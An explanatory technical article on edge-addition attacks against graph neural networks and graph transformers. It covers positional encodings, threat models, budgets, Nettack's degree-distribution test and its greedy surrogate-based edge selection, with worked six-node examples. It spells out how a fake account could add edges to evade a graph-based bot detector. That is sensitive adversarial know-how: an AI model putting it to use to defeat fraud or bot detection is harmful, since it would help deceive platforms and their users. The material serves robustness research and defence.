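# Edge-addition attacks on graph neural networks, and how attackers handle recomputed positional encodings

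## How graph networks and graph transformers classify a node

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about the members of a network, based partly on the connections between them. An edge-addition attack adds a few connections to change a prediction. For example, the operator of a fake account on a social platform can leave its profile unchanged and have the account befriend a handful of ordinary users. If the detector used only the profile, its classification would not change, but if it also considers the account's contacts, it may now classify the account as an ordinary user.

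Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *RoBCtrl* that malicious bots interact with regular users to disguise themselves, and that most work on bot detection overlooks this. They design an attack on bot detectors that are graph neural networks. In the graph these detectors use, each user is a node and each relationship or interaction between two users is an edge. The detector predicts whether each node's label is 1 (bot) or 0 (benign).

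### Graphs, features and homophily

A graph consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. For a graph with $n$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $n \times n$ table in which $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge links nodes $i$ and $j$, and $A_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. Edges here have no direction, so $A_{ij} = A_{ji}$. The degree of a node is the number of its edges, and the matrix $D$ has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each node has features, stored as a row of numbers in a matrix $X$. If a node represents a user account, its features might encode profile data or the text of the account's posts. Node classification uses $A$, $X$ and the known classes of a few labelled nodes to predict the classes of the remaining nodes.

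Edges help with this task mainly because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to belong to the same class. For example, scientific papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, point out that older methods built this assumption into the training objective, although an edge need not mean that two nodes are similar. Their network takes $A$ as an input and learns from the labels how to use it. In a homophilous graph, it tends to learn that neighbours are good evidence of a node's class, so a false neighbour gives it misleading evidence.

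A six-node graph is small enough to work through by hand. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and one edge, 3-4, joins them. The first triangle belongs to class A and the second to class B, so six of the seven edges link nodes of the same class. Each node has one feature, which is 0 for node 1, +1 for nodes 2 and 3, and −1 for nodes 4, 5 and 6. A positive score means the model predicts class A. Node 1 is the target node, the node whose predicted class the attacker wants to change. Its own feature is 0, so its score comes entirely from other nodes.

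### The two-layer graph convolutional network

The standard victim model in this literature is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling. With two layers it computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives each node an edge to itself, so its own features count too, and $\tilde{D}$ contains the resulting degrees. For two linked nodes, the entry $\hat{A}_{ij}$ equals $1/\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}$, where $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, so a link to a node with many links gets less weight. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's values with a weighted sum of its own values and its neighbours' values. The matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$ hold the trained weights, ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and softmax turns each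 row of scores into class probabilities.

Each multiplication by $\hat{A}$ moves information along one edge, so with two multiplications the features of a node three steps away cannot reach the prediction. Kipf and Welling state the general rule that $k$ layers cover the neighbourhood up to $k$ steps.

The six-node graph makes it visible. Set both weights to 1 and leave out ReLU and softmax, so that the scores are simply $\hat{A}^2 x$, where $x$ is the column of features. The score of node 1 is then

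$$0.306\,x_1 + 0.306\,x_2 + 0.265\,x_3 + 0.072\,x_4 + 0\,x_5 + 0\,x_6 \approx 0.50,$$

which is positive, so the model assigns node 1 to class A. Nodes 5 and 6 have a weight of exactly zero. Node 4, two steps away, already pulls the score down a little.

The two-hop rule holds for features, but edges just beyond the two-hop neighbourhood can still slightly affect a node's score. The normalisation also uses degrees, and the degree of node 4 depends on edges that lead further out. Deleting the edge 4-5 raises the weight on node 4 from 0.072 to 0.083 and lowers the score of node 1 from 0.498 to 0.487. Edges further away have no effect, so deleting 5-6 changes nothing.

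This locality makes a GCN comparatively easy to attack, because an attacker can work out how a new edge affects node 1 by recomputing only a small part of the graph. It also limits the model. GCNs are message-passing networks, in which information travels only along edges. Information from nodes 5 and 6 would have to be compressed through the edge 3-4 and would need a third layer to reach node 1. In *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer*, Rampášek, Galkin and colleagues (2022) name this compression, called "over-squashing", as one of the main reasons for moving to transformers.

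### Global self-attention

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, drops the restriction to neighbours. In global self-attention every node takes a weighted average over all nodes of the graph, and the model calculates the weights from the nodes' current numbers. If $h_i$ is the vector of node $i$ and $d$ its length, the raw score and the attention weight for a pair are

$$w_{ij} = \frac{(W_q^\top h_i)\cdot(W_k^\top h_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{w_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{w_{ik}}},$$

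with trained matrices $W_q$ and $W_k$. The new vector of node $i$ is the sum of all $W_v^\top h_j$, each multiplied by $\alpha_{ij}$, where $W_v$ is a third trained matrix. Node 1 now draws on nodes 5 and 6 in the very first layer.

These formulas don't use the adjacency matrix, so attention of this kind compares the contents of nodes and ignores how the graph connects them. Ying, Cai and colleagues (2021) start from this observation in designing their model in *Do Transformers Really Perform Bad for Graph Representation?*. Deleting all seven edges of the example graph, or adding every missing one, would leave all six outputs unchanged. Nodes 2 and 3 would also get identical outputs because both have the feature +1, even though node 3 is on the bridge to the other triangle and node 2 is not.

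Language models have a similar problem with word order, and they solve it by attaching to each word some numbers that encode its place in the sentence. Nodes have no such order. Graph transformers therefore use positional encodings, numbers computed from the graph's edges that tell the transformer where a node lies or how two nodes are related. In the simplest case the model adds them to the features before the first layer:

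$$H^{(0)} = X + \psi(A),$$

where $\psi$ is the rule that turns edges into encodings. Other models append the numbers to the features, or add a number for each pair of nodes to the attention scores.

### The four encodings

Some authors reserve "positional" for encodings of a node's location and call encodings of its surroundings "structural". *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) uses "positional encoding" for anything computed from $A$. This broader usage is sensible when studying attacks, because a new edge can change either kind of encoding.

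**Degree.** The simplest encoding is a node's degree, the number of edges it has. Graphormer, a model by Ying and colleagues, learns one vector for each possible degree and adds it to the features of every node with that degree. This lets the model distinguish node 2, which has degree 2, from node 3, which has degree 3.

**Shortest-path distance** is the smallest number of edges that lead from one node to another. It is defined for pairs of nodes, so the model needs a value for all $n^2$ pairs. Graphormer learns one number $b_s$ for each distance $s$ and adds it to the raw attention score, $\hat{w}_{ij} = w_{ij} + b_{s(i,j)}$, before the softmax. If $b_s$ falls by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ with every step and the features give equal raw scores, node 1 puts a quarter as much weight on node 5 (distance 3) as on node 2 (distance 1). Training sets the values of $b_s$, so a Graphormer's attention can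 be strongly local or hardly local at all.

**Random-walk probabilities.** Imagine a walker who at each step picks one of the current node's edges at random. The matrix $M = D^{-1}A$ holds the probabilities of a single step, and its power $M^k$ holds the probabilities of getting from $i$ to $j$ in exactly $k$ steps. Ma, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Inductive Biases in Transformers without Message Passing*, collect these for walks of up to $K-1$ steps:

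$$P_{ij} = [I, M, M^2, \ldots, M^{K-1}]_{ij}.$$

Their model, GRIT, encodes each pair of nodes with the list $P_{ij}$ and each single node with the diagonal list $P_{ii}$, which holds the probabilities of returning to the start. For nodes 1 and 5 with $K=4$, the list is 0, 0, 0, 1/18. The first non-zero entry is at three steps, which is the shortest-path distance between them. Ma and colleagues prove more generally that a small neural network applied to these lists can approximate all shortest-path distances up to $K-1$ steps. The return probabilities can also show whether a node belongs to a triangle. Node 1 does, because its return probability at three steps is 1/6, and a walker can return in three steps only by going round a triangle.

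**Eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian.** The normalised Laplacian is the matrix $L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$. An eigenvector is a column of $n$ numbers $v$, one for each node, for which $Lv = \lambda v$; the number $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue, and for this matrix it always lies between 0 and 2. What an eigenvector has to do with position is easiest to see from the identity

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{\text{edges } (i,j)} \left(\frac{v_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{v_j}{\sqrt{d_j}}\right)^2.$$

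For an eigenvector of length 1, the left side equals $\lambda$. A small eigenvalue therefore means that linked nodes have similar (rescaled) entries. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and in a connected graph its eigenvector depends only on the node degrees. In the example graph, the second smallest eigenvalue is 0.205, and its eigenvector is positive on one triangle and negative on the other. Models usually keep the eigenvectors of the $k$ smallest eigenvalues, which gives each node $k$ coordinates.

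On the example graph the encodings come out as follows, with the return probabilities standing in for the longer random-walk lists:

| Node | Feature | Degree | Distance from node 1 | Return after 2 steps | Return after 3 steps | Second eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.445 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.445 |
| 3 | +1 | 3 | 1 | 0.444 | 0.167 | 0.322 |
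| 4 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0.444 | 0.167 | −0.322 |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0.417 | 0.167 | −0.445 |
| 6 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0.417 | 0.167 | −0.445 |

Nodes 1 and 6 have the same degree and the same return probabilities because their surroundings look alike. A transformer needs the distances or the eigenvector to place them at opposite ends of the graph.

Unlike the other columns, the eigenvector column is not unique. If $v$ is an eigenvector, so is $-v$, and a program may return either. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Expressive Positional Encodings for Graphs*, describe a worse case, in which several eigenvectors share one eigenvalue and any rotation of them is equally valid. This happens in the example graph, whose eigenvalues are 0, 0.205, 1.167, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.629, because two eigenvectors share the eigenvalue 1.5. Some models flip the signs at random during training so that the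 sign doesn't affect their predictions. Eigenvalues that are close but not equal also cause problems when the graph changes.

### Five architectures

Most of what is known about attacks on graph transformers comes from Foth and colleagues, who attacked five models. These models differ in their encodings and in whether edges also affect the prediction other than through the encodings.

| Model | Encodings | Other routes for edges |
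|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | degree and shortest-path distance | none, if the edges have no features of their own |
| GRIT | random-walk probabilities, for nodes and for pairs | degree rescales the node vectors in every layer |
| SAN | Laplacian eigenvectors with their eigenvalues | separate attention weights for linked and unlinked pairs |
| GPS | Laplacian eigenvectors, in the version under attack | a message-passing step inside every layer |
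| Polynormer | none | message-passing layers before the global attention layers |

SAN (Spectral Attention Network) passes the $k$ smallest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors through a small transformer, then combines the output with the node features. Its main attention treats linked and unlinked pairs separately. For each node, linked nodes (including the node itself) share a total weight of $1/(1+\gamma)$, and all others share $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is a setting. Adding an edge moves a node from the unlinked group to the linked one, which changes the attention abruptly even if the encodings stay fixed.

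Each layer of GPS, a framework by Rampášek and colleagues, adds the output of a message-passing network to the output of ordinary global attention and passes the sum through a small neural network. The user chooses the positional encoding, so a result about GPS is about one configuration. Foth and colleagues used Laplacian eigenvectors because Rampášek and colleagues used them most often, whereas *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?* (2026) uses random-walk return probabilities.

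*Polynormer* (2024) combines local and global attention, and its computation grows only linearly with the number of nodes. It needs no positional encodings because its local layers already use the graph's edges. This makes it a useful comparison, since an attacker who changes the edges only has to rerun the network.

### One graph or many

Developers train these models in two settings. In the transductive setting, training uses all of a single graph, including the features and edges of the nodes the model will later classify, but not their labels. Kipf and Welling's experiment on Cora, a citation network, is typical. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links and 7 topics, and training uses the features of every paper and the labels of 20 papers per topic, or 140 in total. In the inductive setting, developers test the model on nodes or whole graphs that were not used in training. Foth and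 colleagues test node classification this way on a benchmark called CLUSTER.

The setting affects how realistic an attack is. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argue that assuming fixed weights makes little sense in the transductive case, because the developer would train on the altered graph. This problem does not arise when an attacker adds an edge to an unseen test graph, because the model has already been trained. The setting also affects how a transformer's positional encodings are computed. A developer with one permanent graph can compute them once and store them, but a model that receives new graphs has to compute them from the edges of each graph it is given.

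## What the attacker knows, what it may change and how much

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what it knows, when it acts, which edges it may change and how many. An attack's success rate means little without a threat model, because almost any graph model will misclassify a node if the attacker may rewrite the whole graph.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Call the target node $t$ and its correct class $c$, and write $z_{t,k}(A)$ for the score that the model gives the target for class $k$ when the adjacency matrix is $A$. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the best score of any other class:

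$$m_t(A) = z_{t,c}(A) - \max_{k \neq c} z_{t,k}(A).$$

Below zero, the model misclassifies the target. Let $C_t$ be the set of nodes that have no edge to the target yet, and let $A_S$ be the adjacency matrix after the attacker has linked the target to every node in a set $S$. With a budget of $\Delta$ edges, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{S \subseteq C_t,\ |S| \leq \Delta} m_t(A_S),$$

while the features and the trained weights stay as they are. The attack succeeds if it finds a set with a negative margin.

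The scores can be the raw outputs or the logarithms of the class probabilities, because converting one to the other subtracts the same amount from all of a node's scores and leaves the margin unchanged. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases its objective on the change in the true class's probability instead of the margin. If that probability drops from 0.99 to 0.60 in a two-class problem, this measure records a large effect, although the model still classifies the node correctly. The margin avoids this problem because its sign shows whether the predicted class has changed.

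In the six-node graph, node 1 has degree 2 and three possible new neighbours, nodes 4, 5 and 6. If class B always has score zero, then node 1's score is its margin. Recomputing $\hat{A}^2x$ for every possible set gives:

| New neighbours of node 1 | Margin |
|---|---|
| none | 0.498 |
| 4 | 0.227 |
| 5 (or 6) | 0.127 |
| 4 and 5 (or 4 and 6) | −0.019 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.103 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | −0.187 |

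With $\Delta = 1$ the attacker fails. With $\Delta = 2$ the attacker succeeds with any pair of new neighbours, and 5 and 6 are the best pair.

Trying every set stops being possible very quickly. A target of degree $d$ in a graph of $n$ nodes has $n-1-d$ candidate edges, so the number of sets within the budget is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\Delta} \binom{n-1-d}{k}.$$

The version of the citation graph Cora-ML that Zügner and colleagues attacked with Nettack has 2,810 nodes, each a paper. A paper with three neighbours could be linked to 2,806 others, so there are 3.9 million ways to add two edges to it and about $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ ways to add five. Checking every set of five at a million sets per second would take about 46 years. Practical attacks therefore take shortcuts. Nettack adds one edge at a time, so it needs only about 14,000 evaluations to add five.

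A shortcut can miss the best set of changes, so a failed attack does not prove that the target is safe. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) calls a prediction robust only if it stays the same on every permitted graph. It reduces the proof to computing the worst-case margin, which is the smallest margin over those graphs and the same value the attacker is looking for.

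### Goal, knowledge, timing and access

**Goal.** Under the formula above, the attacker succeeds with any wrong class. An attacker who wants one particular class instead maximises the lead of that class over all the others, which is at least as hard. For a bot detector with two classes, the two goals are the same. Fang and colleagues use "targeted attack" to mean an attack on one chosen node, whereas in work on images it usually means an attack towards one chosen class.

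**Knowledge.** A white-box attacker knows everything, which in *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on provable defences, means the whole graph, the node features and the classifier. Nettack uses the graph and the features but not the victim classifier. It chooses edges by optimising against a surrogate model, a simpler stand-in for the victim, and then applies them to the victim, which makes it a transfer attack. Other attackers can only submit graphs and read the predictions.

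Zügner and colleagues also tested how much of the graph the attacker has to see. They gave Nettack only the nodes closest to the target, trained the surrogate on that part and applied the changes to the full Cora graph. A direct attack still did considerable damage when the attacker saw 10% of the graph.

**Timing.** In an evasion attack the attacker changes the graph at test time and the weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack the developer trains the model on the changed graph, so the weights become a function of the attacker's choice:

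$$\theta^*(A_S) = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; A_S),$$

where $L$ is the training loss. An exact solution would require training a new model for every candidate set. Nettack sidesteps this by computing the attack with fixed surrogate weights and training the victim on the result.

**Access.** Zügner and colleagues define a set of attacker nodes and require every changed edge to have at least one end in that set. The set contains only the target in a direct attack and only other nodes in an influencer attack.

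Direct attacks are much stronger than influencer attacks. In Zügner and colleagues' experiments on Cora, a GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly when trained on the clean graph, 1% when retrained after a direct attack, and 67% when retrained after an influencer attack through five of the target's neighbours. Nettack could change features as well as edges in these tests. Direct edges are also stronger in the six-node graph, where the best one lowers the margin to 0.127, while the best new edge that avoids node 1 (between nodes 2 and 5, or 2 and 6) lowers it to 0.337. In the test with partial graphs, an influencer attacker needed to know more of the graph (75%) and make more changes than a direct attacker.

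### Why white-box evasion is the worst-case test

A white-box attacker, who knows everything, can do at least as well as one who knows less, because it could copy the other's plan. When the model's weights are fixed, it can also calculate the target's exact margin on any candidate graph before adding an edge. If the best possible white-box attack doesn't change the prediction, no attacker who knows less can change it at test time with the same budget.

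This argument is about the true minimum, and a particular white-box algorithm may fall well short of it. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary search that needs only the model's outputs. On average it reduced accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack, even though the strongest competing attacks had access to gradients. The argument also doesn't cover poisoning, where the attacker can influence the model's weights.

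One objection to the white-box assumption is that few outsiders know a detector's weights. Another problem arises when an evasion attack changes a graph that the developer already had during training. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) show in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that a defender can then cheat to achieve perfect robustness without losing accuracy. The model stores the clean training graph and uses it in place of any changed version that someone submits.

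This can happen unintentionally during training. Gosch and colleagues trained a flexible graph network on attacked versions of Cora, using labels that an earlier model had predicted from the clean graph. The network was almost perfectly robust because it had memorised which label went with which node's features. They conclude that evasion tests make most sense where the graph changes naturally after training, since an attacker could then hide among the ordinary changes. *AuditVotes* and *EvA* follow this advice and keep the test nodes out of the training graph.

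### Budgets

The simplest budget is a fixed number of edges. It is easy to compare across papers, but five new edges affect a node that had two edges far more than one that had two hundred.

Nettack sets its budget to $\Delta = d + 2$, where $d$ is the target's degree. Zügner and colleagues chose this budget because they had observed that high-degree nodes are harder to attack. Fang and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer GCN, assuming that most neighbours share the target's class and that all adversarial edges carry equally harmful information. Each neighbour's weight shrinks as the target's degree grows, so a single false neighbour matters less.

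The rule is generous, because an attacker who spends the whole budget on additions will have added $d+2$ of the target's $2d+2$ edges, which is always a majority. After Nettack used this budget, the model correctly classified only 0.3% of targets with one to five neighbours and 5% of those with a hundred or more.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues set the budget as a share of the edges at the attacked nodes. For a single target, this is a share of its degree, and a small share can allow the attacker no changes. For example, 10% of six edges rounds down to zero.

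Attacks on many nodes often set the budget as a share of all edges in the graph, which causes the opposite problem. Without a limit per node, the attacker could make most of its changes in a few neighbourhoods. In their work on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues point out that 5% of the edges in Cora-ML amounts to 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 edges. The 798 seems to count each edge in both directions, since Zügner and colleagues list 7,981 edges for this graph, but even 399 changes would be about 70 times the average degree.

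One remedy is to cap the growth of every node's degree, for instance at half its original value. The cap applies to both ends of a new edge. A node with one edge cannot gain another, because that would double its degree. This excludes some of the nodes most useful to the attacker, since low-degree neighbours have the largest weight in a GCN.

For a single target, the rules compare as follows:

| Budget rule | Target of degree 2 | Degree 6 | Degree 20 |
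|---|---|---|---|
| Five edges | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Degree plus two | 4 | 8 | 22 |
| 10% of degree, rounded down | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Degree may grow by half | 1 | 3 | 10 |

These differences can determine whether an attack succeeds. In the example graph, an attacker that may add two edges to node 1 can change its class, but one that may increase the node's degree by at most half can add only one edge and fails.

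Budgets also differ in which changes they count. Nettack has a single budget for added edges, deleted edges and changed features. Lai and colleagues set separate limits, $r_a$ for additions and $r_d$ for deletions, so an edge-addition attack is the case $r_d = 0$.

### Nettack's degree-distribution test

A budget limits the number of changes but not how conspicuous they are. In many real networks, the number of nodes with degree $x$ falls roughly like a power law, $x^{-\alpha}$. Zügner and colleagues therefore accept a new edge only if the degrees before and after the attack could plausibly come from the same power law. The test has four steps.

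1. Collect the $n$ degrees that are at least $d_{\min}$ and estimate the exponent as $\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_i \ln \frac{d_i}{d_{\min} - 1/2}\right]^{-1}$. Do this for the clean graph, for the changed graph and for both lists of degrees pooled together.
2. Calculate the log-likelihood $l$ of each of the three lists under its own estimate, a measure of how well the power law fits.
3. Compare separate fits with a common one: $\Lambda = 2\,[\,l(\text{clean}) + l(\text{changed}) - l(\text{pooled})\,]$. If the two graphs have the same degrees, $\Lambda$ is zero.
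4. Accept the change if $\Lambda < 0.004$.

The formula printed for the second step is wrong. It reads

$$l = n \ln \alpha + n\alpha \ln d_{\min} + (\alpha + 1)\sum_i \ln d_i .$$

The standard reference is *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007), which gives the density $p(x) = \frac{\alpha-1}{d_{\min}}\left(\frac{x}{d_{\min}}\right)^{-\alpha}$ for the continuous case. Taking logarithms and adding up over the sample yields

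$$l = n \ln(\alpha - 1) + n(\alpha - 1)\ln d_{\min} - \alpha \sum_i \ln d_i .$$

The last term must be negative, because high degrees are rare under a power law and so make a sample less likely. The wrong sign probably comes from *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions* (Bessi, 2015), which Zügner and colleagues cite for the test. Its likelihood has the factor $1/x^{\alpha+1}$, which gives a minus sign when taking the logarithm, but the paper prints a plus. Both papers also use a formula for a power law with exponent $\alpha+1$, although the estimate in the first step is for exponent $\alpha$.

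The error can change whether the test accepts an edge. Suppose that 2,000 nodes have degree two or more, that the natural logarithms of their degrees average 1.4, and that $d_{\min} = 2$. An attacker links a target of degree 3 to five other nodes of degree 3. The printed formula gives $\Lambda \approx 0.0044$, so the test rejects the fifth edge. The corrected formula gives 0.0023, so the test accepts all five. In this case the mistake makes the test stricter, so it doesn't make the attack look stronger than it is.

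Zügner and colleagues present the threshold of 0.004 as very conservative, but their reasoning assumes independent samples, which a graph and its attacked copy are not. For large independent samples from one power law, $\Lambda$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceeds 0.004 about 95% of the time, so the test would flag 95% of such pairs. A graph and its attacked copy share nearly all their degrees, so $\Lambda$ starts close to zero. The estimate of $\alpha$ is also rough at low degrees. Clauset and colleagues found it accurate to about 1% only when the minimum is around 6 or more, and the average node in Cora-ML has fewer than six edges.

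In practice the test restricts the attacker very little. Zügner and colleagues report that Nettack still succeeded under its constraints, and that without them the degree distribution drifted further and further from the original. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that an attacker could lower its scores on existing noticeability measures by 64% to 100% while losing hardly any attack strength, and that the measures detected only severe changes. The paper proposes training a graph network to score each edge by how likely it is to be an attack.

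Another test measures homophily, the similarity between each node's features and those of its neighbours. Foth and colleagues applied it to their attacks on a fake-news benchmark, where the model classifies whole graphs. Even with a budget of 25%, homophily did not fall noticeably, and for most of the models it rose with the budget. No attacked graph scored lower than the training graphs, so a defence that removes nodes with unusually low homophily would not have removed any. These attacks could add nodes, however, so the result does not directly apply to attacks that add a few edges at one existing node.

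### Can added edges change the true class?

An adversarial example should change the prediction without changing the true label. A person can check this for an image by looking at it, but checking it for a graph is much harder. If edges are evidence about a node, adding enough of them should change a good classifier's prediction.

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested this on artificial graphs. Each node belongs to one of two classes. It links to each node in its own class with probability 0.63% and to each node in the other class with probability 0.15%, values that match the Cora citation graph. The features of the two classes overlap, and a parameter $K$ sets the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. Because they knew how the graphs were generated, they could compute the Bayes classifier, which picks the most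 likely class given all the evidence.

They then linked each test node to nodes of the other class and counted how often the most likely class changed. Since they only added edges, the numbers apply directly to edge-addition attacks:

| Edges added | Weak features ($K=1$) | Strong features ($K=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% |
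| degree of the node | 55.4% | 21.9% |
| degree plus two | 99.4% | 51.7% |

A short calculation explains the last row. Each neighbour multiplies the odds in favour of its own class by $0.63/0.15 = 4.2$. If all $d$ original neighbours belong to the target's class and the attacker adds $d+2$ from the other class, the other class has two more neighbours, so the edges favour it by $4.2^2$, or about 18 to 1. Only very informative features can outweigh that. On these graphs, a model that keeps its original prediction under Nettack's full budget is therefore usually making a mistake.

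Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. For a GCN at $K = 0.5$, with a budget equal to the node's degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of the robustness measured in a conventional test with a deliberately weak attack. Under Nettack, it made up 11.4%.

This undermines the attack literature less than the table suggests, at least for comparisons between models. When the attack was strong, Gosch and colleagues got consistent rankings of the models whether or not they corrected for changes in the true class, but under weak attacks the correction could change the rankings considerably. The problem is also smaller at small budgets, since a single added edge changed the most likely class for fewer than one node in ten at $K = 1$. The evidence for real graphs is indirect. On Cora-ML, a GCN's prediction for half of the nodes with a single neighbour survived more than ten edge changes. Gosch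 and colleagues conjecture that the most robust predictions are over-robust, but they have no reference classifier for Cora-ML to check this.

Another option is to choose a task where the correct answer can always be computed. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) has networks count small patterns in a graph, such as cycles of four nodes. The true count is known after each edge is added or deleted, and one version of the test permits only changes that preserve it. This makes it possible to tell whether an edit changed the correct answer in counting tasks, but not in tasks such as classifying papers or users.

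For the fake account that befriends ordinary users, "true class" can mean what the account actually is or the class that best fits the data. The account is still a bot, but the data may now fit an ordinary user better, in which case even the best possible classifier would misclassify it. For the platform this is still a successful attack, but a more robust network would not fix it because the particular model is not at fault. The platform would need other evidence, such as how the friendships came about.

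### Can real attackers add these edges?

Zügner and colleagues think a real attacker probably has access to only a few nodes, and not to the target. The usual definition of a direct attack lets an attacker who controls the target link it to any node, but on many platforms the other user has to accept the request. In a citation network, an author can choose what a new paper cites but cannot make an older paper cite it.

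To include such limits in the optimisation problem, one removes from $C_t$ every node that the attacker could not reach and solves the problem on the smaller set. The minimum over the smaller set cannot be lower than over the full set, so a model that withstands every unrestricted attack also withstands every realistic one within the same budget. However, a successful unrestricted attack may have used edges that no real attacker could create, so the success rate of unrestricted attacks is only an upper limit on the practical danger.

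Some researchers instead use node injection, in which the attacker creates new nodes, chooses their features and links them to existing ones. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) presents this as the more practical option. Opening fake accounts is easier than editing other people's friendships, but the injected nodes still need edges to real nodes, so the attacker may again need other users' consent.

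Edge additions are most plausible in networks where one party can create a link alone or where the other party accepts almost any link, as with follower relations, product reviews and small payments.

### Why additions deserve separate study

Many papers treat adding and deleting edges as one operation, flipping an entry of the adjacency matrix, but the two are very different for an attacker. An attacker targeting a Cora-ML paper with three neighbours can delete any of three edges or add any of 2,806. Lai and colleagues note that most attacks on graph neural networks tend to add edges rather than delete them, and Fang and colleagues restrict their method to additions because earlier studies found additions more powerful.

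In the six-node graph, the best single deletion at node 1 is edge 1-2, which lowers the margin from 0.498 to 0.302. Deleting both of the node's edges isolates it and lowers the margin to exactly zero, leaving none to delete, whereas two additions lower the margin to −0.103. In a homophilous graph, deletions mostly remove evidence for the correct class, while additions supply evidence for a wrong one. Fang and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to graphs in which linked nodes usually belong to different classes.

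Attacks that only add edges are also harder to hide from a degree test, at least in principle, because each new edge raises the degrees of two nodes. An attacker who can also delete edges can swap the endpoints of pairs of edges, and Gosch and colleagues point out in *Revisiting Robustness* that this could rewire an entire graph without changing its degree distribution.

Edge additions are also harder to certify against than deletions. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters a prediction. A common way to obtain one is to take the model's most common prediction over many randomly altered copies of the graph, and covering additions means inserting random edges into those copies. Inserting each missing edge with a probability of 10% would add about 394,000 false edges to the 7,981 real ones in Cora-ML, and Lai and colleagues report that accuracy falls below 50% at this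 noise level even without an attack.

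## How Nettack scores and picks the edges to add

Nettack adds edges one at a time. To attack a paper in Cora-ML, it has to compare about 2,800 candidates for every edge it adds, so the attack is practical only if each comparison takes little computation. Zügner and colleagues therefore replace the GCN with a linear model, for which a short formula gives the exact effect of an edge from a few node degrees and links near the target.

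### The linear surrogate

The surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. With nothing between the two layers, their weight matrices multiply into a single matrix $W$, which has one column per class:

$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2 X W\right).$$

Zügner and colleagues train this model on the clean graph and keep $W$ fixed for the whole attack. They treat 20% of the nodes as labelled, using half of these to fit the weights and half to decide when to stop training.

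The product $C = XW$ contains one number per node and class, the evidence that the node's own features supply for that class. The target's score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of this evidence over all nodes:

$$z_{t,k} = \sum_v [\hat{A}^2]_{tv}\, C_{vk}.$$

A new edge changes the weights $[\hat{A}^2]_{tv}$ but not $C$. In a real GCN the two are not separate, because the ReLU is applied after a node's features are mixed with its neighbours', so a new edge also changes what each node passes on.

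Nettack maximises the surrogate loss

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{k \neq c}\,[\hat{A}^2 C]_{tk} - [\hat{A}^2 C]_{tc},$$

which is the surrogate's margin with the sign reversed. Once it is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) classes Nettack as a "gray-box" attack because Nettack trains its own surrogate instead of using the victim's weights. A white-box attacker could keep Nettack's search and replace the surrogate's loss with the victim's margin. The attacker could then no longer use the short formula and would have to run the victim on every candidate graph, or at least on the part near the target.

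### The greedy loop

For direct edge additions, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and compute $C$.
2. List the permitted edges. These are the edges from the target to every node it is not yet linked to, except those that would fail the degree-distribution test (whose sign error Zügner and colleagues have since corrected in the paper and the code).
3. For each permitted edge, calculate $\mathcal{L}_s$ on the graph with that edge added.
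4. Add the edge with the highest value.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget is spent.

The full version of Nettack also lists edge deletions and feature changes as candidates, and in each round it makes the change with the highest loss. An influencer attack uses the same loop but permits different edges.

Nettack keeps adding edges after the surrogate misclassifies the target. This makes sense for a transfer attack because the victim's margin differs from the surrogate's, and the extra edges make the victim more likely to misclassify the target too.

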